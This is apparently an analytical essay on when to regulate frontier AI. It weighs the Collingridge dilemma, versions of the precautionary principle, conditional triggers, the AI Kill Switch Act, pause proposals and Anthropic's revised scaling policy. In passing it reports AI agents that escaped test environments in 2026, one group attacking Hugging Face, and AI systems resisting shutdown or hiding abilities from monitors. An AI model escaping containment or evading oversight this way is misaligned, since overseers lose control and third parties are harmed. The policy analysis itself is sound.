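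Real technologies may not keep these proportions. The entrenchment Collingridge had in mind is usually slow. It took decades to rebuild cities around the car. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of the economy will have had little time to reorganize around it. Short timelines could therefore weaken the control horn of the dilemma, because lawmakers would face a less entrenched technology than they would in 2045.

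But there are faster ways to lose control. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, or withdraw a cheaper training method once researchers know it. If the danger becomes clear only after one of these steps, *K* comes after *C*, and waiting would give lawmakers knowledge they could not use, however quickly they legislated. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognize the harm only after much of it has happened.

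If the interval is short, starting earlier may help more than working faster. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) simulates institutions trying to catch up with the spread of AI. Starting a year earlier reduced the burden on society by about 64 percent, while more efficient enforcement reduced it by about 30 percent. These figures mostly reflect the structure of the model, in which the turning point for institutions is twice as sensitive to the starting date as to the length of the rollout. The simulation also compares two ways of delivering a response, so it does not help a legislature decide which response to deliver.

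### When danger and political will arrive together

A fast-moving technology might also be easier to control than a slow one. Henderson predicted that with leaded gasoline, "conditions will grow worse so gradually", and gradual harm gives a government little reason to act in any particular year. If AI changed society dramatically within two years, the same officials and voters who saw the danger could respond to it.

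Parson's account of nuclear power supports this possibility. The possible disasters were so frightening that there was no significant political opposition to strict control, only disagreement about the details. A few alarming AI incidents could have a similar effect while frontier development is still limited to a few companies. Lawmakers would then gain the knowledge and the political will to regulate at the same time, and might lose little by having waited.

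The events of 2026 only partly fit this. The White House responded quickly to the models' hacking abilities, but Congress passed no frontier safety law.

The hopeful case also depends on what the first serious accident is like. Regulators often controlled polluting technologies only after they had spread, and Parson counts this as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", without sudden collapses or irreversible damage. Someone who expects transformative AI soon can consistently wait for danger and political will to arrive together, but only if they believe the danger will become obvious while it is still survivable.

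### Correctable rules and correctable AI

Collingridge applied his criterion to technologies, but it works for laws too. The table shows how it applies to some choices developers and lawmakers face. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Decision | How soon a mistake would show | Likely damage before correction | How to correct it |
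|---|---|---|---|
| Require incident reports | Probably at the first serious incident that the definition misses | Some wasted paperwork, or a missed warning | Amend the definition |
| Write particular safety tests into a statute | Possibly late, if models pass while hiding dangerous abilities | Wasted work and false confidence | Pass another statute |
| Pass no law | Possibly only after an accident | Anything from nothing to a catastrophe | Pass a law, with its full lead time |
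| Offer a model to a few customers through the company's own servers | Often early, if the company monitors use | Limited by the number of customers | Withdraw the model |
| Publish a model's weights | At any time | Potentially very large | Nobody can recall the copies |

These ratings are rough, but they suggest that the criterion favors both correctable rules and correctable AI development. It counts against a detailed statute that only another statute can change, and against publishing the weights of a model whose dangers nobody understands. Passing no law is easy to reverse in theory, but if that is a mistake, lawmakers may discover it too late or only after serious harm. People who oppose early rules because such rules are hard to change should therefore worry at least as much about developers' hard-to-change decisions.

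Leaving the correctability of AI entirely to developers is hard because flexibility costs money, and competition, which Collingridge counts among the obstacles to control, discourages companies from paying for it. His criterion gives lawmakers a reason to act if companies do not all agree to be careful, but it does not strictly imply binding regulation, since they might agree.

A correctable rule should also be quick to correct relative to the time left. California will probably need until January 2028 to close the gap that OpenAI's agents exposed in SB 53. That is fast if transformative AI is 20 years away, but if it arrives in 2028, there may be no time for a second correction. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes a way to start correcting before the technology exists, by studying possible futures and how people might respond to different regulations. Collingridge would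 have doubted the predictions, but such a study could still expose a bad definition at the draft stage.

Applied strictly, the criterion might forbid transformative AI. Liebert and Schmidt think that taking it seriously could stop the development of new technologies, and Genus and Stirling see a tension between small steps and problems that need urgent, large-scale change. This is a serious objection for most technologies, but if people could not correct an AI system after turning it on, some would think it right to ban the system until they could.

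Croy's more moderate proposal is that some of the technologies under development should be correctable, but not necessarily all. That makes sense for educational software, his main subject, because a school can switch to a better program if one fails. The proposal offers much less protection if a single uncorrectable AI system could harm everyone, including people who chose the safer options.

Parson would accept early controls under uncertainty, even somewhat excessive ones, if regulators could later tighten, loosen or redirect them. To allow this, he would give technically competent bodies more authority, including some power to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover. He acknowledges that this would move power away from elected lawmakers and raise questions about accountability and how companies could appeal. As with a power to block models, short timelines would make those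 questions harder because courts and legislatures would have little time to set limits.

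## What precautionary principles say about delay

Parson would accept controls on a technology before anyone has proved it dangerous, which is the basic idea behind precautionary principles. People often sum it up as "better safe than sorry", but lawmakers cannot work out from that whether to ban frontier AI, test it or only ask for reports. Some versions of the principle allow almost any policy, including waiting, while others would stop most AI development.

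### Harm, evidence and action

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions of the precautionary principle have three parts: a harm, some uncertainty about it, and an action. A version is strong if a minor harm or slight evidence is enough to trigger it, or if the action it prescribes is drastic.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one argument for delay but does not require any particular measure. The table compares Principle 15 with other versions that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

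| Version | Harm | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures because of the uncertainty |
| Disclosure version | Potential risks | Uncertain | Tell the people at risk what is known |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
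| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects | Nobody fully understands them | Do not proceed |
| Prohibitory version | Substantial harm | Uncertain potential | Ban the activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk |

Stronger versions usually drop the requirement that precautions be cost-effective. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* gives the example of Aven's version, which requires people to either take precautions or give up the activity, whatever the cost.

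*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a strong version of the precautionary principle to AI. It argues that governments should not authorize an AI product for the market until its potential harms, including any existential threat, are "fully understood". It also argues that developers should bear the burden of proof, because the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it, as Judge Weeramantry argued in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls for safety guarantees even earlier, before a company builds a potentially dangerous system, because someone could steal a model that its developer never meant to release. The agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were also unreleased, which supports this concern.

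The standard of proof determines how demanding such a rule is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that developers would have to prove safety with absolute certainty. Developers would have to show safety to some agreed threshold, instead of critics having to show danger. But "fully understood" is a very high threshold. Nobody fully understands how a large AI model works, so a government that applied that threshold literally would keep every frontier model off the market. If developers only had to pass outside tests for a few specific dangers, the rule would be close to what Amodei has supported since June 2026.

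Shifting the burden of proof also gives companies a reason to look for dangers that they might otherwise prefer not to know about.

### What Principle 15 rules out

Governments wrote Principle 15 for the environment, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Under the principle, uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous does not justify delay, but uncertainty about whether a proposed rule would help can justify it. This is because the principle covers only cost-effective measures, and a measure that does not work is not cost-effective.

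Anthropic's reasoning in 2023 and 2024, as Amodei describes it, was mostly of the second kind. Ball's 2024 essay gave both reasons. Principle 15 would rule out his wish for clearer evidence of danger as a reason to postpone a cost-effective measure, but it would allow his hope that waiting would lead to a better law.

Critics call weak versions like this one trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Sunstein thinks these versions are still useful because some people do demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming "until we are sure" that it is really a problem.

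### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk to health or the environment. A rule against taking such risks therefore gives no guidance.

The prohibitory version of the precautionary principle forbids both frontier AI and a ban on it. Developers can't show that frontier AI poses no appreciable risk, but supporters of a ban can't show that the ban is safe either. It might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, or give the lead to a less careful country. The principle also forbids waiting to regulate, so this objection to a ban removes one argument against delay but doesn't support delay.

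Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. For example, they tend to dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and forget what it might provide. Either side of the AI dispute can make this mistake. Someone who demands proof that a law will do no harm before legislators pass it is applying a strong precautionary principle to laws, and has to explain why the principle does not apply to AI.

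Counting only credible threats does not always remove the contradiction. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that scholars of the principle all seem to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility of harm. But in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution itself poses a credible threat. A worldwide ban on AI, for example, would need a powerful authority to enforce it, and officials could plausibly abuse that power.

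### Gardiner's conditions, applied to AI

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited principle, which Sunstein (2024) discusses at length in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Gardiner's principle uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, if you choose option A you either get $100 or get shot, and if you choose option B you either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B.

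Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule, since it would reject any gamble with a slightly worse downside, however large the prize. Gardiner therefore applied it only under conditions that he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are.
- The people choosing care relatively little about gains beyond what the safer option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
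- Those outcomes are realistic.

The condition that probabilities be unreliable seems to hold for AI catastrophe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, whereas Matthew Barnett thinks the risk is very low. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10 or 60 percent. Someone who expects powerful AI soon can still accept that these probabilities are unreliable, because past trends are some evidence of when it will arrive but much weaker evidence of what it will do.

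Complete ignorance is rare, though, and Sunstein notes that a rough range is often enough to judge a rule. If a catastrophe kills a million people and each life is valued at $10 million, near the figures American regulators use, the loss is $10 trillion. Scott Alexander estimates that testing adds about 1 percent to the cost of training, or $250 million for a $25 billion model. If the model has a 1 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, and testing removes one-hundredth of that chance, the expected benefit is $1 billion. Someone who thinks the risk is above 1 percent could therefore support a testing rule without relying on maximin, provided its indirect costs were not much larger than the direct cost.

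**Unacceptable and realistic outcomes.** Most people would call extinction or a pandemic that killed millions unacceptable. Evidence such as the escaped agents shows that some kinds of catastrophe are realistic, but not that extinction is likely. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, highlights the distinction between decisive risks, which come from one abrupt event, and accumulative risks, which build up gradually. Gardiner's conditions fit decisive risks better, because each decision that adds to an accumulative risk may seem to have an acceptable outcome.

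**Little to gain.** This is the most doubtful condition. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety, and that the best cases may include what he calls miracles. Short timelines make these gains more immediate. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases by 2030 probably cares a great deal about that gain.

Gardiner can reply that the condition is about relative value. He thought climate policy met it because the costs of cutting emissions, though large, were manageable compared with the possible damage. On a stricter reading by the economist Jonathan Aldred, the condition holds when some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. Many people would put extinction in that category. But a dying patient might accept a real risk of extinction for a cure, so the condition may not hold for everyone.

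Whether the condition holds also depends on the policy. A disclosure rule gives up almost none of AI's benefits, and a few weeks of testing gives up little. A permanent worldwide ban would give up nearly all the benefits of more advanced AI.

The policies that require people to give up little do not guarantee safety. In Steel's summary of Gardiner, the precaution has to ensure that people avoid the catastrophe. Disclosure and testing may make a catastrophe less likely, but extinction is still possible under either, as it is with no rule. Maximin compares policies only by their worst outcomes, regardless of probability, so it cannot rank these options. It might favor a worldwide ban, which could remove the danger for as long as it held, but a ban would also require people to give up the most.

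### When forgone benefits count

Another decision rule, minimax regret, gives weight to the benefits that people would lose. The regret from a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. This example uses invented values.

| Choice | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
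|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay and test | 95 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Neither maximin nor minimax regret recommends building now. Maximin recommends never building, because then nothing bad can happen. Minimax regret recommends delaying and testing, because never building would mean a regret of 100 if AI turned out to be safe. If testing worked less well, so that dangerous AI still caused a harm of 200, minimax regret would also recommend never building.

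"Delay" in this example means delaying the technology, and something has to make developers test it. Commercial pressure might be enough, but anyone who expects companies to race each other has reason to doubt that.

### Steel's consistency test

Steel thinks Gardiner's principle avoids paralysis only because it is limited to easy cases. If a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe at almost no cost, nearly every decision rule recommends it. Real disputes involve costly precautions that might fail, and Gardiner's core case gives little guidance about those.

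Steel bases his own principle on the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. He lets the harm, the required evidence and the precaution vary from case to case, within two limits, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

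A precautionary principle that restricts anything that might possibly cause a catastrophe fails with AI, because a ban might possibly cause one too, and the principle would then restrict the ban. If lawmakers instead require credible scientific evidence of a catastrophic threat, evidence that models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks could justify outside testing. This principle would contradict itself only if there were similar evidence that testing could cause a catastrophe. The race with China is the most likely source of such evidence, but testing seems too small a burden to decide the race. The principle can therefore probably support testing without also ruling it out, though this might not be true of a long unilateral pause.

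Someone who wants to delay substantive rules could defend the delay on grounds of efficiency. If disclosure would protect people as well as mandatory testing and costs less, it is the better choice. But Steel's method starts by choosing a safety target, and a rule that takes effect too late will not meet it. On a short timeline, "disclosure now, testing later" is therefore acceptable under this method only if lawmakers can impose testing before the danger arrives.

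Steel also warns against comparing costs in a way that makes uncertainty "grounds for continual delay". This warning counts against someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 and asks for more research, but never says what finding would be enough. It does not rule out a delay that ends at a stated date or after a particular finding.

In the agricultural economist Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, lawmakers need less evidence for a precaution that is likely to produce more evidence. Incident reports and outside tests fit that description well. A duty to use one particular safety technique would usually need stronger evidence.

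### Sunstein's principles for catastrophe

Sunstein wants to replace strong versions of the precautionary principle, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he defends taking precautions against worst cases when an outcome could be catastrophic. One reason is that people often fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Another is that politicians may delay without good reason when voters would pay for a precaution immediately but benefit only in the distant future.

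Short timelines should weaken the political reason for delay, since many current officials would still be in office if a catastrophe happened in 2028. If Congress has still been slow to act, perhaps many members do not believe the short forecasts, or think voters would give them little credit for preventing a disaster.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) suggests that regulators facing an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For example, a government might hire testers or create emergency powers so that it could respond quickly to a warning. Rinehart also described options, but in his account lawmakers keep theirs simply by not acting.

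In 2024, Sunstein applied his views to AI. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and caution does not sacrifice a great deal. He offers no rule for harder cases, but he considers strong protective measures reasonable where "wait and learn" would be imprudent. He says AI may be such a case, and accepts that people might take too many precautions.

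The best-known critic of strong precautionary principles would not necessarily oppose strong AI rules. He describes reasons for acting before the evidence is complete, and a person who expects little warning of a danger and a long lead time for responding to it has that kind of reason.

### Winter and Bullock's objections

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who write about AI law, take the possibility of transformative AI seriously but reject what they call the "hard" precautionary principle, under which developers would have to prove that AI is not dangerous. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), they argue that because every revolutionary technology has risks, this principle would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, even if the prohibition did more harm than the AI. They think governments should avoid heavy rules for now and build up their capacity to regulate.

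Winter and Bullock object less to the European version of the precautionary principle. The European Commission's 2000 guidance says that precautions should be proportionate and take account of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes a principle of this kind, and they accept that it might be compatible with their own view.

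A harder argument for them to answer is that extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They call this theoretically sound but think the benefits of AI might also be infinite, because AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise destroy civilization, and a richer society might be better at avoiding catastrophes.

Infinite stakes do not automatically favor caution. But if the stakes are infinite on both sides, how soon people reach the good future matters very little compared with their chance of reaching it. Extinction would end AI's benefits, which a delay usually only postpones. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilization each year, and AI would remove them. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who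 puts the risk at 50 percent, as Irving does, would find that reduction easy to believe, but someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless would not.

This reply assumes that a delay would end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it would, because people are unlikely to abandon such a valuable technology forever. She considers the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulation. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the LessWrong writer wolajacy argues that a pause would scare off investors and might be very hard to reverse, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. If that is right, a pause could also cause an irreversible loss. But the argument depends on a halt large enough to end the investment boom, which ordinary testing requirements probably would not do.

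Winter and Bullock also object that if democracies restrict AI, research will continue in authoritarian states. Like other versions of the race argument, this objection counts mainly against a unilateral ban.

Some who reject precaution start instead from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is a reasonable starting point for most inventions, but the historical record cannot include the worst case, a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. The record also includes technologies that governments regulated, such as aircraft and medicines, so it is weak evidence of how those technologies would have turned out without rules. Sunstein cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that people rely on the present as a guide to the future far more than experience justifies.

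### Which versions allow delay

The versions differ on whether someone can delay substantive rules, and on how much the forecast matters.

| Version | With short timelines | With long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 15 | Allows delay because a rule would not be cost-effective, but not merely because the danger is uncertain | The same |
| European Commission's version | Allows delay if its expected costs, including the harm a late rule would fail to prevent, are lower | The same, but easier to justify |
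| Sunstein's version for irreversible harm | Allows delay if the government pays now for the ability to act in time | The same, with more time to prepare |
| Steel's version | Allows delay if a later rule can still meet the safety target | The same, but easier to meet |
| Gardiner's version | Condemns delay if a rule would reliably prevent catastrophe and sacrifice little, which few AI rules would | Allows delay if lawmakers can still prevent the catastrophe later |
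| Versions that ban AI until developers prove it safe | Condemn delay | Condemn delay |

Delay is wrong on any timeline under the proof-of-safety versions, because they depend on what developers can prove, not on when transformative AI will arrive. For example, the prohibitory version would have kept off the market the 2025 models that might have helped novices develop biological weapons, even if transformative AI were 50 years away.

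Some advocates of prohibition do stress urgency. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". But a proof-of-safety principle gives a critic the same objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect decades of gradual change, as to someone who expects transformative AI in 2028, so it cannot show that short timelines make delay inconsistent. To show that, a critic needs a version of the principle in which the time left to act matters.

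## Preparing now and binding later

Winter and Bullock, who reject the "hard" precautionary principle, do think the time left to act matters. They call their own plan "radical optionality". Governments would spend heavily now on becoming able to regulate AI well, and would hold back heavy rules until they clearly needed them. Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. Developers may really build transformative AI within the next ten years.
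2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock accept both the usual argument for waiting, which is uncertainty about what AI will do, and the usual argument against it, which is that institutions are slow. They would therefore postpone heavy rules but start hiring, testing and collecting information now.

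### What the plan would cost, and whom it would bind

The plan is "radical" because of its budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", while placing only negligible burdens on AI companies. They argue that a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over, even if there is a 95 percent chance that the measure is wasted. (In a milder version of the essay, which Jack Clark quoted in his newsletter, Import AI, the amount is "extraordinary".)

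That depends on how large the benefit is. Suppose a $1 billion program has a 5 percent chance of working and, if it works, cuts the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected benefit is $500 million, half the cost. If it would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected benefit is $4 trillion. Almost unlimited spending therefore makes sense to prevent extinction, but not to prevent every smaller disaster.

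The actual requests are modest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. That is about 0.3% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. Political capital is scarcer than money, and nobody has an almost unlimited amount of it.

The table lists Winter and Bullock's main proposals.

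| Measure | What it would involve | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies publish their safety policies | Yes |
| Reporting | Companies give officials more sensitive information in confidence, such as test results and security measures | Yes |
| Audits | Auditors check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether it follows the policy | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Companies may not punish employees who report serious dangers to the government, even if nobody has broken a law | Yes |
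| Testing | Congress puts CAISI on a permanent legal footing, and governments subsidize independent testers | Not by itself |
| Security | The government writes standards for protecting model weights and could make them a condition of federal contracts | Only contractors |
| Hiring | Agencies pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies | No |
| State laws | Congress does not override them until it has decided on a federal approach | It leaves existing duties in force |

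Several of these measures are binding regulation, and an audit of whether a company's precautions are adequate goes beyond disclosure. Someone who supports the whole list wants more binding law on frontier AI than Congress has passed. They would delay only stricter rules, such as licensing or limits on development.

Winter and Bullock have good evidence that reporting would place little burden on developers. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced systems report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. Running the tests is a much larger burden than reporting them, but the leading companies already run many of them. The evidence on audits is weaker. Winter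 and Bullock call the burden of audits "fairly minimal" if lawmakers design them well, but give no estimate.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Information and expertise alone do not restrain anyone. Winter and Bullock therefore suggest that regulators consider conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified event happens.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments that apply if a model has a certain dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. The developer must then have certain safeguards in place or delay. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to stop determined users from getting that advice and make it very hard for terrorists to steal the model. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, or regulators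 can enforce them.

Karnofsky thinks people with different timelines could agree on such a rule. Those who expect the capability soon would expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive would expect the rule to require little more than tests.

For someone with short timelines, though, a conditional rule delays regulation very little. If they expect a model to reach the tripwire in 2027, they are supporting safeguards that bind developers in 2027, and they need the legislature to pass the rule before then.

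A standby power is similar, except that officials decide what to do once the trigger occurs. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Lieu–Moran bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create one. It covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The table shows what such a trigger has to specify.

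| Part of the trigger | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Whether an AI system has caused serious unintended harm, resisted shutdown, hidden its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal nobody intended | Whether an agent that escapes from a test still counts as being in "structured testing", which the bill excludes |
| Who takes it | The company reports an incident within 15 days of learning of it, and the homeland security secretary decides after consulting two other officials | How the secretary would hear of an incident that the company missed |
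| Threshold | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage for unintended harm, and no minimum harm for the other cases | How serious the other cases must be |
| Action | A proportionate order, up to a complete shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying | What the company must do to have the order lifted |
| Time allowed | The company obeys "as soon as practicable"; it has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, who has five days to answer, and 60 days to go to court | How quickly the secretary must decide, and how long the order lasts |

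The bill would avoid one weakness of California's SB 53, under which a loss of control is reportable only if someone is hurt. But its exclusion for testing could bring back part of that weakness. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after breaking out of a test environment. The bill defines one kind of structured testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. Legislators would do better to settle this before passing the bill than to leave it to a court during an emergency.

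The secretary could act only after an incident. To prevent the first catastrophe, a trigger has to be based on what models can do, and it needs a safety margin because tests and safeguards take time. Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that a model is near the tripwire, not waiting until it has clearly crossed it.

That margin depends on how fast the government and developers can respond. Suppose models become dangerous once they can complete software projects that would take a skilled person 160 hours, and that it takes six months after a test to get working safeguards in place. IFP cites data in which the length of project that models can handle doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in six months, so the trigger would have to be set at 88 hours. If safeguards took a year, the trigger would have to be 49 hours. If safeguards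 took six months but the doubling time fell to four months, the trigger would have to be 57 hours.

A slow government has to intervene earlier, on weaker evidence, and will regulate more models that would have been harmless. This is a good reason to build government capacity first, even for people who mainly want to avoid unnecessary regulation.

### Plans for slowing AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The AI Futures Project had already called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In August it responded to the employees' letter with more detailed proposals for the United States alone. The AI Futures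 Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options:

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Fixed shares of computing power.** Companies use at least 70 percent to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
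- **Older models only.** Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk limit.** Outside assessors with access to each company estimate the danger from its work, and the company has to keep the risk below a limit such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group would start with a pause if necessary, then move to fixed shares or the restriction to older models, and introduce the risk limit once assessors were ready.

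Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, so a company could meet a safety quota by relabeling other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code from work done under the quota. A company that used the quota to improve its models would then pay for the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best systems, because publishing the work would reveal secrets. The group would therefore start with a quota of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

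The risk limit is much looser than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high", but it uses 75 percent as an illustrative figure for the risk from development at full speed. It also warns that a government could abuse a risk limit more easily than a rule about computing power, because an assessor's judgment is harder to check.

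The group is confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strict limits immediately, but all want to start moderate trials now. They think waiting for the milestone is dangerous because the government might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees it has reached this one.

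IFP is less sure that slowing AI would be worth it. It recommends 23 preparatory measures and thinks most of them would be useful even if automated AI research turned out to be safe. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP's researchers warn that their preferred way of slowing AI will be impossible later unless the government prepares now. So people can consistently support preparing for a rule before deciding whether they want it.

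### Deciding when to use the option

Winter and Bullock do not say exactly when governments should stop preparing and start regulating. They write that a substantive response could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and "dire risks to public safety are manifesting", but they give no test for either condition. Bullock (2026) admits that people may not agree on when AI has become advanced enough to require regulation. One of his readers replied that deciding when to exercise the option is the harder problem.

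The defence that nobody yet knows enough to choose a trigger is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. Winter and Bullock themselves cite Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and they think a developer could probably have legally released such a model without warning. Lawmakers could write a trigger for that danger without predicting anything else about AI. Someone with short timelines who adopts the plan should supply at least one such trigger, or a date for reconsidering, because otherwise binding rules could easily come after transformative AI has arrived.

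The plan's vagueness also makes it convenient for AI companies, which would avoid heavy rules for an unspecified time while taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Anthropic's Clark agreed with every recommendation, but he had advocated many of them for years, and his support does not show that the recommendations are wrong.

Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support the plan too, because much stricter rules have no realistic chance of passing soon and supporting the plan doesn't require anyone to stop campaigning for them. This is persuasive as long as preparation doesn't become an excuse for opposing every stricter bill. A company can show that it means to accept binding rules later by supporting a specific trigger for them.

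### How companies moved their own thresholds

The best evidence about conditional rules comes from the companies that adopted them voluntarily. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, promising stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. Part of the policy worked, since in May 2025 the company activated stronger protections against model theft and against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it could do so at reasonable cost.

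In February 2026, before reaching the higher levels, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, describe three important changes:

- Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.
- It turned a commitment to protect its models from theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry.
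- It raised the next threshold for automated AI research. The old one was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The new one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had, and it added regular risk reports. Williams and Freund came to think it was better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place promises it would not follow. But Mowshowitz reports, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

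Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change, and both matter for designing a legal trigger. One was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the safeguards when it was unsure, and a law could require the same.

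The other reason was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Other companies had already prepared for this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found similar provisions at several companies. If each company may relax its requirements when another does, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for all of them.

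In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision, explains that one purpose of the original policies was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. The policies did not have to be ironclad to do this, he argues, as long as companies would be embarrassed to fall short. This is a reasonable defense of the policies as a management tool, but it does not justify relying on them in place of law.

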